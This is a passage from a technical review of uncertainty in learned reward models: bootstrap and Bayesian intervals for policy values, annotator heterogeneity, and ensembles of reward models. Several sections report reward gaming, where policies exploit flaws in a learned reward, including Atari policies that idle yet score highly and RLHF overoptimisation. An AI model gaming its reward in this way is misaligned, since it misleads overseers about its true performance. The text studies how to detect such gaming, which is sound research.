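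A large reward model has thousands of unnamed features, so nobody can check them one by one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, propose a single measure called connectivity. Each pair of candidate reward functions has a ratio, which is their average squared disagreement on the training comparisons divided by their disagreement on the responses being evaluated. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio over all pairs. If it is zero, two reward functions can fit the comparisons equally well and still disagree on the responses being evaluated.

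Pukdee and colleagues trained linear reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them on general-purpose prompts from UltraFeedback, one of the four. Connectivity is in units of 10⁻⁴.

| Training data | Connectivity to the test responses | Test pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 75% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 74% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 78% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 82% |

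The two datasets with the lowest connectivity emphasise safety, which may explain why they were less useful for general-purpose prompts. UltraFeedback did best even though it had lower connectivity than SHP. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to larger reward differences between its responses. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so the accuracies measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

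### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

An evaluator who can limit how far the learned reward overstates the true one can rank policies by a cautious score. Ishikawa and Tamano (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning*, do this for rules that assign medical treatments. They assume a known allowance U, which may vary from case to case but is always large enough that r* ≥ r̂ − U. Averaging over a policy's decisions gives

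V(π) ≥ E_π[r̂] − E_π[U].

The right-hand side is a certified lower bound on the policy's true value. Suppose A and B have average learned rewards of 0.70 and 0.66. Subtracting an average allowance of 0.10 from each gives bounds of 0.60 and 0.56, so A stays ahead. If A often gives unusual answers, its allowance might be 0.15 and B's 0.05. The bounds are then 0.55 and 0.61, and B moves ahead. Ishikawa and Tamano conclude that reward uncertainty changes the ranking only when the allowance depends on the policy.

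Even in the second case, the bounds do not prove that B is better, since A's true value could be 0.55 or higher. To prove it, the evaluator would also need an upper bound below 0.61 on A's value, but U does not provide one because it does not limit how far the learned reward understates the true reward.

Ishikawa and Tamano's bound for finite samples subtracts a further amount for sampling error. For a single rule fixed in advance, with rewards between 0 and 1 and treatments assigned by coin flip, that amount can be as small as 0.12 with 1,000 patients and 0.04 with 10,000, at 95% confidence. The allowance U does not shrink with more patients. Their theory also takes U as given, and U can't be calculated from comparisons that never varied a feature.

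### Annotators who differ

The calculations so far treat all annotators as equally consistent. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let consistency depend on characteristics such as age and education. In their model, all annotators share the same reward, but each one's choices depend on the reward difference multiplied by a personal scale. They fix part of the scale in advance, because otherwise doubling every scale and halving every reward would fit the data equally well.

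Estimating the scales uses up some of the information in the comparisons. Let γ be the parameters that determine the scales. The information left about the reward weights η is

I_ηη − I_ηγ I_γγ⁻¹ I_γη,

where I_ηη is the information there would be if the scales were known. The subtracted term reflects the difficulty of telling a large difference between responses from an unusually consistent annotator. If it removed a fifth of the information about every weight, the first-step standard error in the two-feature example would rise from 0.042 to 0.047.

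Liu, Lu and Sun fitted this model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM to estimate what they call annotators' rationality. Annotators aged 55 to 64 scored 0.28 higher than the baseline age group, and people somewhat familiar with language models scored 0.20 higher than the baseline group for familiarity. The model allows only one reward for everyone, so a group can also score low because its members want something different. The 95% interval for the older group, 0.277 to 0.289, is probably too narrow. The method treats all comparisons as independent, but the 1,500 annotators contributed about 28 each, and each annotator's age was the same in all of them.

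As an illustration, Liu, Lu and Sun compared two language models, Zephyr and Dolly, on 805 prompts. They recorded a tie whenever the 95% interval for the difference in reward between the two answers included zero. On one prompt the rewards were 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval ran from −1.138 to 1.183, so the result was a tie. On another the rewards were 1.445 and −0.101, and the interval ran from 0.384 to 2.708, so Zephyr won. Counting each tie as half a win, Zephyr's win rate was 50.4%, or only six more wins than losses.

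These intervals do not account for the cancellation of shared errors. Liu, Lu and Sun add the variances of the two rewards, reasoning that the answers are independent because they come from different models. But both rewards are calculated with the same estimated weights, so they share errors. If two answers had identical features, the difference between their rewards would be exactly zero, with no error, but adding the variances would still give an interval √2 times as wide as the interval for one reward. A formula based on the difference in features might have turned some of the ties into wins or losses.

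Differences in taste are harder to handle than differences in consistency, because the evaluator has to decide whose average reward to estimate. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A by 1 unit and 30% prefer response B by 4 units. The average reward over the population favours B by 0.5. If each person makes one choice, A wins 51.7% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to those choices favours A by 0.07. A population in which everyone prefers A by 0.07 would produce the same data.

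*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) starts from a proof that one comparison per person cannot recover the population's average reward, and studies how many repeats would be enough. If everyone in the example compared the two responses twice, their two choices would agree 71% of the time in the divided population and 50% of the time in the uniform one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related result by Qin and colleagues showing that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more responses. Such a ranking, like repeated comparisons, supplies several linked judgements from the same person. But averaging rewards still requires treating a unit of reward as equal across people. Someone with a fitted difference of 4 may care more than someone with a difference of 1, or may just choose more consistently.

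### Errors that more data will not shrink

Fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to a divided population is an example of wrong-model error. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the fit converges to the Bradley–Terry model that is closest, on average across the pairs in the dataset, to the true choice probabilities. The fit therefore depends on which pairs the developer collected.

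Circular preferences show how much this can matter. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes that they occur when people judge different comparisons by different qualities. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. A reward model trained only on A–B and B–C pairs would put A ahead of C by 1.7, but one trained only on A–C pairs would put C ahead of A by 0.85. With enough comparisons, both models would have very narrow intervals.

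Pukdee and colleagues simulated the effect with a small neural network. Increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 reduced the average error in predicted choice probabilities from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley–Terry model was correct, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when it was wrong. In both cases the fitted rewards kept moving closer to the best Bradley–Terry approximation, so an evaluator could not have detected the wrong model by checking whether the fit converged.

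Some ways of collecting data make this error more likely. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model holds if the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt come from independent sources, but warn that it may fail when someone produces the preferred response by editing the rejected one. Independence is hard to test in long texts, but an evaluator can have annotators compare the two policies' answers directly and check whether they choose each policy as often as the reward model predicts.

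## How can a distribution over rewards become an interval for a policy?

Preference data leave many rewards plausible. An evaluator can draw a large number of them and score the policy under each one. If the middle 95% of the scores run from 0.15 to 0.25, that range is the interval. This works for neural networks too, because it measures the spread of the scores rather than the parameters.

The two main ways to draw rewards are the bootstrap, which refits the reward model on resampled comparisons, and Bayesian methods, which sample from a posterior, the probability distribution over possible rewards given the data. Ordinary comparisons leave the reward's zero point arbitrary, so the interval is usually for the difference in value between two policies on the same prompts.

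### The bootstrap, step by step

The bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced, imitates the collection of new data by drawing from the data already in hand. To get a 95% interval for the difference in value between policies A and B, an evaluator would:

1. Fit the reward model to the m comparisons, score both policies' answers to the n evaluation prompts, and record the average difference, Δ̂.
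2. Draw m comparisons from the original m with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Refit the reward model on this new set, using the same training procedure.
4. Draw n evaluation prompts with replacement, keeping both policies' answers to each one.
5. Score those answers with the refitted reward and record the average difference, Δ*.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 about 1,000 times.
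7. Find the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of Δ* − Δ̂ and subtract each from Δ̂ to get the two ends of the interval.

Step 7 reverses the spread of the refits around the original estimate. Suppose the original estimate is 0.20 and the middle 95% of the refitted values run from 0.16 to 0.27. These values fall up to 0.04 below the original estimate and up to 0.07 above it. If the original estimate differs from the truth in the same way that these values differ from the original estimate, the truth lies between 0.20 − 0.07 = 0.13 and 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24.

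In the earlier one-feature example, the refitted weights would have a standard deviation of about 0.065. The bootstrap interval would then run from about 0.15 to 0.25, the same as the interval from the two-step formula.

### What to resample

The bootstrap assumes that the units it resamples are independent. In the earlier example of 50 annotators with correlated errors, resampling single comparisons would break up each annotator's judgements and give a half-width of about 0.052. Resampling whole annotators, each with all 20 comparisons, would give the correct half-width of about 0.088.

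Evaluation prompts need the same treatment. Suppose a policy answers each of 1,000 prompts ten times, and scores for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. Treating the 10,000 answers as independent would make the second-step standard error too small by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 1.9. If some prompts also appear in the preference data, the evaluator can draw prompts once per repeat and use both the comparisons and the evaluation answers for each prompt drawn. The interval then includes the covariance between the two steps without a separate formula.

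Each refit must score both policies. Suppose the feature averages 1.4 in A's answers and 1.0 in B's. With a common refit, an error in the weight affects only the difference of 0.4, and the first-step standard error is 0.4 × 0.065 = 0.026. If the evaluator scored A with one refit and B with another, the errors would no longer cancel, and the standard error would be 0.065 × √(1.4² + 1.0²) = 0.11, more than four times the correct value.

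### The cost of refitting

Refitting a linear reward a thousand times takes seconds or minutes, but doing the same with a large network means training a thousand reward models. Even far fewer refits take a lot of compute. *RewardUQ* tested reward models with up to 32 billion parameters, but only up to 4 billion for methods that adapt the network itself instead of adding a small reward layer on top.

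An evaluator can use fewer refits by estimating only a standard error instead of the 2.5% quantile. The estimated standard error is typically off by about 10% with 50 refits and by about 35% with 5. Another option is to freeze the network and refit only its last layer. This takes so little compute that it can be repeated thousands of times, but it leaves out uncertainty about the layers below.

Resampling causes a further problem for flexible networks. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct comparisons, and the rest of the resample consists of duplicates, which a large network can memorise. If the developer stops training when accuracy on held-out comparisons peaks, they have to separate the held-out set before resampling. Otherwise copies of the same comparison end up in both the training and held-out sets.

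### Bias and maxima

The bootstrap measures how far refits move from the original fit, so it can correct only errors that recur when the fitted reward is treated as the true reward. For example, logistic regression on a few comparisons tends to overestimate weights. The refits then overestimate the fitted weights, and step 7 shifts the interval to compensate.

The bootstrap does not detect most first-step bias. If half the annotators click at random, every resample includes random clicks, and all the refits understate the reward differences. The earlier penalty on large weights has a similar effect. Refits with the same penalty average about 0.165, the same as the original estimate, so the bootstrap shows no bias.

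The bootstrap can also fail when the target is not a smooth function of the data, meaning that a tiny change in the data can abruptly change how the target responds to further changes. A maximum is the standard example. Suppose an evaluator tests five policies and reports the highest estimated value. If all five have the same true value and their estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.03, the reported value will be 0.035 too high on average.

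In the resampled data, each policy varies around its own estimate, so the five policies no longer look equal. The policy that ranked first by luck stays first in most resamples. The bootstrap therefore detects an average overestimate of only 0.014, about 41% of the real one. More data shrink both overestimates in proportion, so the bootstrap still misses the same share. The evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing the best policy with one half of the data and estimating its value with the other. This requires splitting both the comparisons and the evaluation prompts, because an error in a shared reward would carry over into the estimate.

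### An early test of the conditions

Researchers were using the bootstrap for policy values before anyone had checked when it was valid for the direct method. *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kostrikov and Nachum, 2020) derives conditions for its validity when the evaluator cannot run the policy and has only a log of another policy's actions and rewards. No reward model is involved, but the value still depends on quantities estimated from limited data.

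Kostrikov and Nachum proved that the bootstrap's coverage approaches the intended level as the log's size n grows, with an error proportional to 1/√n. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that every situation and action the policy can reach has at least some fixed minimum probability of appearing in the log. Limiting the ratio between the policy's frequencies and the log's is not enough, because if an action is very rare in the log, the estimate relies on a default value until the action appears once, and then it jumps. Kostrikov and Nachum call the minimum-probability condition strong and note that it almost never holds when states or actions are continuous.

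The same jump can happen with preference data. Suppose only 3 of 1,000 comparisons vary some feature. About 5% of resamples will contain none of the three, and in those the feature's weight will stay at its starting value or shrink to zero.

Kostrikov and Nachum tested the bootstrap on Frozen Lake, a small grid world, with 200 simulated datasets for each setting. Coverage was close to the target for large datasets but fell far below it with fewer than 50 episodes. With a single record, every resample is identical and the interval shrinks to a point. They fixed this by adding two copies of each record, one with the reward raised by a quarter of the rewards' standard deviation and one with it lowered by the same amount. Coverage was then close to the target even for small datasets, and usually a little above it. Preference data contain no observed rewards to alter in this way, and flipping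 some choices at random would shrink the fitted reward differences.

On three simulated robot tasks, they used neural networks and penalised large weights (a form of regularisation) to make up for gaps in the log. Without the penalty, some intervals were so far off that they fell outside the plotted range. The penalty made the intervals more stable, but some missed the true value on the HalfCheetah task. Their theory predicts this trade-off. With enough regularisation, the bootstrap is valid for any log, but the interval is for the regularised value, not the true one. In their early experiments, training several models on the full dataset without resampling gave poor intervals.

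### Sampling rewards from a posterior

A Bayesian evaluator starts by assigning a probability, called the prior, to each possible reward before seeing any comparisons. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the Bradley–Terry probability of the recorded choices. A Bayesian method can take all its draws from one posterior, whereas the bootstrap needs a new fit for every draw.

*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) introduced a method of this kind, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX). *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) developed it further. Both papers applied it to Atari games. The learner receives 12 recorded games and a label for which game is better in each of the 66 pairs, but not the scores.

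A neural network first learns to turn each screen into about 64 features. Brown and colleagues then freeze the network and treat the reward as a weighted sum of these features. They draw the weights by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which repeatedly proposes a small random change to the current weights. If the new weights have a higher posterior probability, the algorithm accepts them. If they are half as probable as the current ones, it accepts them half the time. Over a long run, the chain visits each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability.

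Because the reward is linear, a policy's value is its average total features, Φ, multiplied by the weights w:

V(π) = wᵀΦ.

The evaluator estimates Φ once, from 100 games in the 2020 experiments, and multiplies it by each sampled w to get a distribution over the policy's value. The fifth percentile of that distribution serves as a 95% lower bound. Drawing 100,000 rewards took about five minutes on a laptop. An older Bayesian method needed more than ten hours for one draw because it has to train a new game-playing agent for every proposed reward.

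This distribution includes uncertainty about the weights but treats the features Φ as known. *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation* (Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez, 2019) also allows for error in the features. Its lower bound uses a low estimate of each feature with a positive weight and a high estimate of each feature with a negative weight. Someone evaluating a chatbot could simply resample the prompts for every draw of the weights, as in step 4 of the bootstrap.

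### The Breakout tests

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Both teams tested four policies, A to D, saved at successive stages of training on the real score. They also tested a policy trained on the most probable reward in the posterior, and one that never releases the ball. That last policy scores nothing, but its game lasts a very long time, so a learned reward that adds a little for every moment of play would give it a high value. The predicted values for the two years are on different scales.

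| Policy | True score (2019) | Predicted mean (2019) | Lower bound (2019) | True score (2020) | Predicted mean (2020) | Lower bound (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 0.8 | −1.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 16.6 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 15.8 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| C | 26.7 | 12.4 | 7.5 | 27.7 | 10.6 | 5.8 |
| D | 43.8 | 21.5 | 11.6 | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Trained on the most probable reward | 419.7 | 2,030.4 | 75.7 | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 |
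| Never releases the ball | 0.0 | 6,256.2 | −134.9 | 0.0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |

The means and the lower bounds both ranked A to D correctly in both years. In 2019, the policy that never releases the ball had by far the highest mean but the lowest bound. Brown and Niekum suggested that lower bounds could help detect policies that exploit flaws in a learned reward.

The 2020 results weaken that suggestion. The useless policy, which scored 0, had a bound of 1.0, higher than A's. The best policy in the table, which scored 401, had the lowest bound. An evaluator who rejected policies with low bounds would have rejected the best policy while keeping the useless one.

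Brown and colleagues point out that the best recorded game scored only 32, so the comparisons included no play that reached the upper bricks. Those comparisons did not rule out a reward for hitting only the lower ones. Long games also add more features to the total, which magnifies any error in the weights. A policy can therefore get a low bound just because it behaves differently from the training examples, even if it behaves well.

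Adding one game from each of these two policies to the ranked examples fixed the problem. The bound for the high-scoring policy rose to 289.1, and the bound for the one that never releases the ball fell to −13.5. But someone first had to suspect these policies and judge their games correctly.

In Seaquest, another Atari game, the posterior put most of its probability on rewards that overvalued a policy that did nothing. That policy scored zero in the game, but its lower bound was 842.5, compared with at most 25.4 for policies A to D. Among policies A to D, longer games had higher scores. If the recorded games followed the same pattern, nearly every plausible reward would have favoured survival. Adding one ranked example of doing nothing lowered the policy's bound to −578.2.

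These experiments test whether the bounds rank policies correctly, but don't measure how often the bounds hold. Bayesian REX fixes the length of the weight vector at 1 because the preference comparisons it learns from don't determine the scale of the reward, so its bounds are not in units of the game score.

### Laplace approximations

MCMC can be slow when there are many weights or comparisons. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on its peak. Near the peak, the logarithm of the posterior is roughly a downward-curving parabola, and the exponential of such a parabola is a normal curve. The covariance of the weights is the inverse of H, the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log-posterior at the peak, so a sharper peak means less uncertainty.

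For a linear reward with a normal prior on the weights, *RewardUQ* gives

H = (sum over comparisons of p(1 − p)uuᵀ) + λI,

where u is the difference in features, p is the predicted probability of the choice, I is the identity matrix and λ measures how tightly the prior holds the weights near zero. The sum is the Fisher information from the two-step formula. The first-step variance of a value difference becomes dᵀH⁻¹d, where d is again the average difference in features between the policies. With λ at zero this equals dᵀΣd/m, so the Laplace interval is the two-step interval with a prior added.

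Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, apply the approximation to the last layer of a language model with 70 million parameters. That layer has about 512 parameters, so H has about 262,000 entries, compared with about 5 × 10¹⁵ for the whole network. Their training also updated about 6 million parameters in the last two layers, and the posterior omits uncertainty about nearly all of them.

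Cercola and colleagues used the posterior to choose which answers to compare next, with another reward model standing in for the human annotators. After 1,400 comparisons, their best reward model predicted 59.7% of held-out choices correctly, compared with 56.1% for one trained on randomly chosen pairs. This suggests that the posterior contains useful information about where the reward is uncertain, but they did not calculate intervals for policy values.

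The prior matters most where the comparisons contain no information. In Section 2's case of 4,096 features and 1,000 comparisons, the information matrix had no inverse. Adding λI makes H invertible, but the comparisons can inform at most 1,000 directions in the space of weights. In the remaining directions, of which there are at least 3,096, the posterior is the same as the prior.

The two policies differ by 0.1 on the feature that never varied, whether an answer is in the user's language. With λ = 1, the feature's weight has a standard deviation of 1 and adds 0.1 to the uncertainty of the gap. With λ = 10, it adds only 0.03. Raising λ from 1 to 10 would shrink the fitted weight for detail by only about 4%, so the two settings would predict held-out comparisons almost equally well. Developers often choose λ by how well the model predicts such comparisons, but they can't tell from this test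 which interval is right.

*RewardUQ* reports an uncertainty for each response, but an evaluator cannot combine these as if the errors were independent. If 10,000 responses each have a standard deviation of 0.3, their average has a standard deviation of 0.003 if the errors are independent, but 0.3 if all the responses share the same error. An evaluator can account for shared errors by using dᵀH⁻¹d or by averaging the scores separately under each sampled reward. *RewardUQ* also omits the factor p(1 − p) to save computation. This factor is at most 0.25, so where the data outweigh the prior, the standard deviations are at most half their correct size unless the evaluator rescales them.

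An approximate posterior can cover more than a network's last layer and still be fast to compute. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, track a normal distribution over 200 directions in a network's full parameter space and update it after each comparison. On 12 simulated control tasks, their method was over 40 times as fast as last-layer MCMC. On the one task where they checked, its predicted choice probabilities were closest to the observed frequencies. Their networks were small, and they say it is unclear whether the method would work for reward models the size of large language models.

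### What both routes take for granted

The bootstrap and the posterior both assume that the true reward belongs to the family being fitted. If it does not, more data make both intervals narrow around the policy's value under the best-fitting reward in that family, which is the wrong reward. Zhou and Biyik saw signs of such a mismatch when they replaced simulated choices with crowdsourced human ones. None of the five methods they compared fitted the human choices well, which they attribute to differences between annotators that a single reward cannot capture.

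The width of a bootstrap interval depends less on the assumed model of choice than the width of a posterior interval does. Resampling whole annotators allows for correlated errors even if the evaluator has no model of them. A standard posterior treats the comparisons as independent, so its interval would be as narrow as one from resampling single comparisons. To correct this, the evaluator would have to model the differences between annotators.

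Both methods also need comparisons that cover the policy's behaviour. Where they don't, the bootstrap interval may be far too narrow, and the width of the posterior depends on the prior. Neither method applies to an off-the-shelf LLM judge, although an evaluator can resample the trusted labels used to correct the judge.

Freezing the network adds the assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of its features. In the 2019 tests on Enduro, a racing game, the policy with the highest score had the lowest bound. Brown and Niekum suspected that the features were overfitted to the rankings. In the 2020 version, the network also learned to predict things like the next screen and the player's last action, and the bounds for Enduro then ranked all seven policies correctly. The earlier posterior could not reveal that its features were poor, because every reward in it used the same ones. To include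 uncertainty about the features in the interval, an evaluator has to train the network more than once.

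## What does disagreement among reward models measure?

The bootstraps and posteriors that need the least compute vary only a reward model's last layer and keep the rest of the network fixed. To include uncertainty about the rest of the network, developers train an ensemble of several reward models for the same task, with different random seeds or training data. If the members disagree about a policy, at least some of them are wrong, but agreement doesn't show that they are right, because they may all have the same error.

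### Training and scoring an ensemble

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model, replacing its output layer with one that returns a single number, and fine-tuning the result, which means training it further, on preference comparisons. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned five reward models with the same settings but different random seeds. The seed determined the starting weights of the new layer and the order of the comparisons. They trained each model on all of the data because models trained on less of it perform worse.

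To compare two policies, an evaluator has every ensemble member score the same responses and records the difference between the policies' average scores under each member. The standard deviation of these differences is the ensemble's spread. Here is a made-up example with five members.

| Member | Policy A | Policy B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.12 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
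| 3 | 1.62 | 1.47 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Standard deviation | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.043 |

The reward models give each policy widely different scores, perhaps only because their arbitrary zero points differ. They agree much more closely on the difference between the policies' scores.

The spread of 0.043 estimates how much the result from one reward model depends on its seed. Averaging the five members reduces this part of the error to 0.043/√5 = 0.019. Neither figure includes the uncertainty from the limited number of comparisons, because all the members learned from the same ones. In the earlier one-feature example, every seed would give the same fitted weight, since the logistic regression has a single best fit. The spread would be zero even though the weight has a standard error of 0.065. Giving each member its own resample of the comparisons, as in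 the bootstrap, would add this uncertainty to the spread.

### From single responses to a policy

Many methods report an uncertainty for each response instead of for the policy. To combine these, an evaluator needs to know how the errors on different responses are related. Suppose each error has standard deviation σ, and the errors on any two responses have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error over n responses is the sum of all n² covariances divided by n². Of these, n equal σ² and the other n(n − 1) equal ρσ², so the variance is

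σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

With σ = 1, ρ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the variance is 0.1001 and the standard deviation is 0.32. An evaluator who assumed independent errors would report a standard deviation of 0.01. Scoring 10,000 responses instead of 100 hardly helps, because the standard deviation with 100 is already 0.33. Even a correlation of 0.001 would make the standard deviation for 10,000 responses 0.033, over three times what it would be if the errors were independent.

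Correlations like this are normal for a learned reward. One that gives too much weight to length overrates every long response. The spread of policy averages accounts for these correlations without an estimate of ρ, because each member's average already includes the errors its scores share. Averaging the per-response standard deviations instead gives 1 in this example, about three times too large.

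In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on about 50,000 comparisons and measured their disagreement on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The variance of the ten scores for a preferred response averaged more than 4 in each of four categories (a standard deviation of about 2). The models also disagreed about the difference in score between the preferred and rejected responses. Each model's arbitrary zero point cannot explain this second disagreement, because it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

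Banerjee and Gopalan's theory assumes that errors are independent across responses. If they were, averaging over 10,000 responses would shrink a standard deviation of 2 to 0.02. But their ten models are linear layers on top of one frozen network. Each model's errors all come from the same 2,048 weights, so responses with similar features get similar errors. All ten models also share the frozen network, so their disagreement leaves out any uncertainty about it.

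Conformal prediction gives each response an interval with a guaranteed minimum probability of containing its reward. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to predict several quantiles of a response's reward. They then use held-out responses with known rewards to determine how wide the intervals must be to contain, say, 90% of those rewards. For a new response from the same population, the interval has at least a 90% chance of containing the reward.

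This guarantee applies to single responses, so the width of the intervals doesn't show how far off a policy's average score is. Suppose the intervals extend 1 point either side of the score. That width would suit a learned reward that is 1 point too high on every response, and also one that is 1 point too high on half of them and 1 point too low on the rest. The policy's average score would be 1 point too high in the first case and about right in the second. The guarantee may also fail for a new policy, because the held-out responses come from the same population as the training data and the new policy's responses may not. Conformal intervals for an LLM judge's scores have both limitations.

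### Reward models that agree only on familiar responses

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied what makes reward models disagree. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters. The runs differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times for each of three tasks, giving 25 reward models per task and size. One task used human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, and another used human preferences between an assistant's replies. The third was to judge whether a news summary was consistent with its source.

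The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data similar to their training data. For Reddit summaries, the largest models ranked 71.4% of pairs correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at less typical responses. For each post, they took the summary that one reward model scored highest out of 64 and scored it with the other models. The table gives the average scores for the largest models.

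| Model giving the score | One random summary | Chosen from 64 |
|---|---|---|
| The model that chose | 0.67 | 2.88 |
| Same pretraining, different fine-tuning seed | 0.67 | 2.63 |
| Different pretraining seed | 0.67 | 2.35 |

The choosing model improved the summaries by 2.21 points according to its own scores. The gain was 89% as large when scored by models with the same pretraining, and 76% as large when scored by models with different pretraining. Some shortfall is inevitable because a model tends to choose summaries that it happens to overrate, but that doesn't explain why the shortfall was larger when the pretraining differed. When two of the largest models each chose from the same 16 summaries, they picked the same one 57% of the time if they had the same pretraining and 40% of the time if they did not. The disagreements grew when a policy was trained to score well on one of the models.

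Eisenstein and colleagues call this problem underspecification, meaning that many reward models fit the training data equally well but behave differently on other data. An evaluator can't detect it by checking accuracy on comparisons like those in the training data. An ensemble can reveal it, but will miss much of it if the members differ only in their fine-tuning seed. Most ensembles are built this way because pretraining takes so much compute.

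Ensembles with more varied members also made fewer errors. In the same summary task, each ensemble or single model chose one summary from 64, and a judge compared it with an ordinary summary. The chosen summary won 90.0% of the time for an average of five differently pretrained models, 87.3% for five models with the same pretraining, and 85.3% for a single model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have missed errors common to all the models.

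Coste and colleagues got more encouraging results with ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. They tested whether an ensemble prevents overoptimisation, in which a policy's learned reward keeps rising while its true reward falls. With a quarter of the training labels wrong, choosing from up to 12,500 answers by the members' average score still led to overoptimisation. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement prevented it, so disagreement must have been high on some overrated answers. But the "true" reward was another reward model, which had also produced the training labels. Eisenstein and colleagues, who trained on human preferences, found that ensembles reduced the problem without eliminating it.

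### Comparing uncertainty methods

*RewardUQ* compares four ways to attach an interval to a reward. The first is an ensemble of 20 small neural-network heads on a frozen language model. The second is an ensemble of eight adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify the language model itself. The third, dropout, runs a trained network 20 times with random parts of its last layer switched off and measures how much the score changes. The fourth is the Laplace approximation for a single linear layer. The intervals extend two standard deviations on either side of the score for the 20-head ensemble and dropout, but half a standard deviation for the Laplace approximation.

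For both kinds of ensemble, *RewardUQ* can add a training penalty, taken from Eisenstein and colleagues, when the two rewards in a comparison don't add up to about zero. Without this penalty, each member could have a different zero point for every prompt, so the spread for a single response could be large even if the members agreed on every comparison.

The main accuracy test uses pairs in which one response is known to be better. A method counts as confident about a pair if the intervals for the two responses do not overlap. The ranking score is

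CT / [w + 0.2(1 − w)] − CF / [(1 − w) + 0.2w],

where w is the share of pairs ranked correctly, CT is the share ranked correctly with confidence, and CF is the share ranked wrongly with confidence. Suppose a method ranks 70% of pairs correctly, and is confident and right on 40% but confident and wrong on 6%. Its score is 0.40/0.76 − 0.06/0.44 = 0.39.

*RewardUQ* also checks calibration, meaning whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. It groups pairs of responses by the predicted probability that the first is better, then compares each group's average prediction with how often the first response was better. A similar test for the interval bounds penalises a group only if the observed frequency falls outside them. A method that always gave bounds of 0 and 1 would score perfectly on this test, so the result means little without the ranking score.

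The methods learned from three datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and were tested on RewardBench. No method was best throughout. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered most. Methods that froze the language model did much better if it had already been trained as a reward model on 26 million comparisons. Larger models scored higher, but the gains tapered off, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. Calibration errors were typically below 0.10 for the predictions and 0.04 for the bounds, but the bounds became much less reliable for the 20-head ensemble on a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters.

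These tests don't show how well the methods would measure uncertainty about a policy. Intervals can be well calibrated for pairs even if the errors on different pairs are strongly correlated. Starting every member of the ensemble from the same good reward model raises accuracy, but they all inherit that model's mistakes.

### How well spread predicts error

Direct comparisons of disagreement among reward models with their actual error have had mixed results. In an early comparison for language reward models in 2022, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found only a weak relationship between the ensemble's uncertainty and its errors, according to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026). Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble's members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model, which fits what Eisenstein and colleagues found a year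 later.

Disagreement was more useful in *Wrong Together* (2026), which tests language models that simulate users. If we pick one invalid and one valid estimate of a difference at random, the models disagree more on the invalid one 87% of the time. For estimates of absolute levels, the figure is about 71%. Variation between runs of a single model was far less informative. For five of the six simulators, it predicted which of the simulator's own estimates were invalid only 51% to 58% of the time, where 50% is chance. Disagreement between models predicted this 75% to 80% of the time on the same estimates. An evaluator with an LLM judge would therefore probably learn more from adding a second judge than from rerunning the first.

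Even when an ensemble's spread shows where errors are likely, it may greatly understate their size. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested ensembles that predict a robot's next state. Every ensemble's errors were larger than its spread implied, even one step ahead. The mismatch was smallest when members were trained independently. When members shared most of their network, the ratio of error to spread was 3.8, compared with 0.8 for a well-calibrated ensemble. Ensembles of reward heads on a frozen network have a similar design, though the exact ratio is unlikely to carry over.

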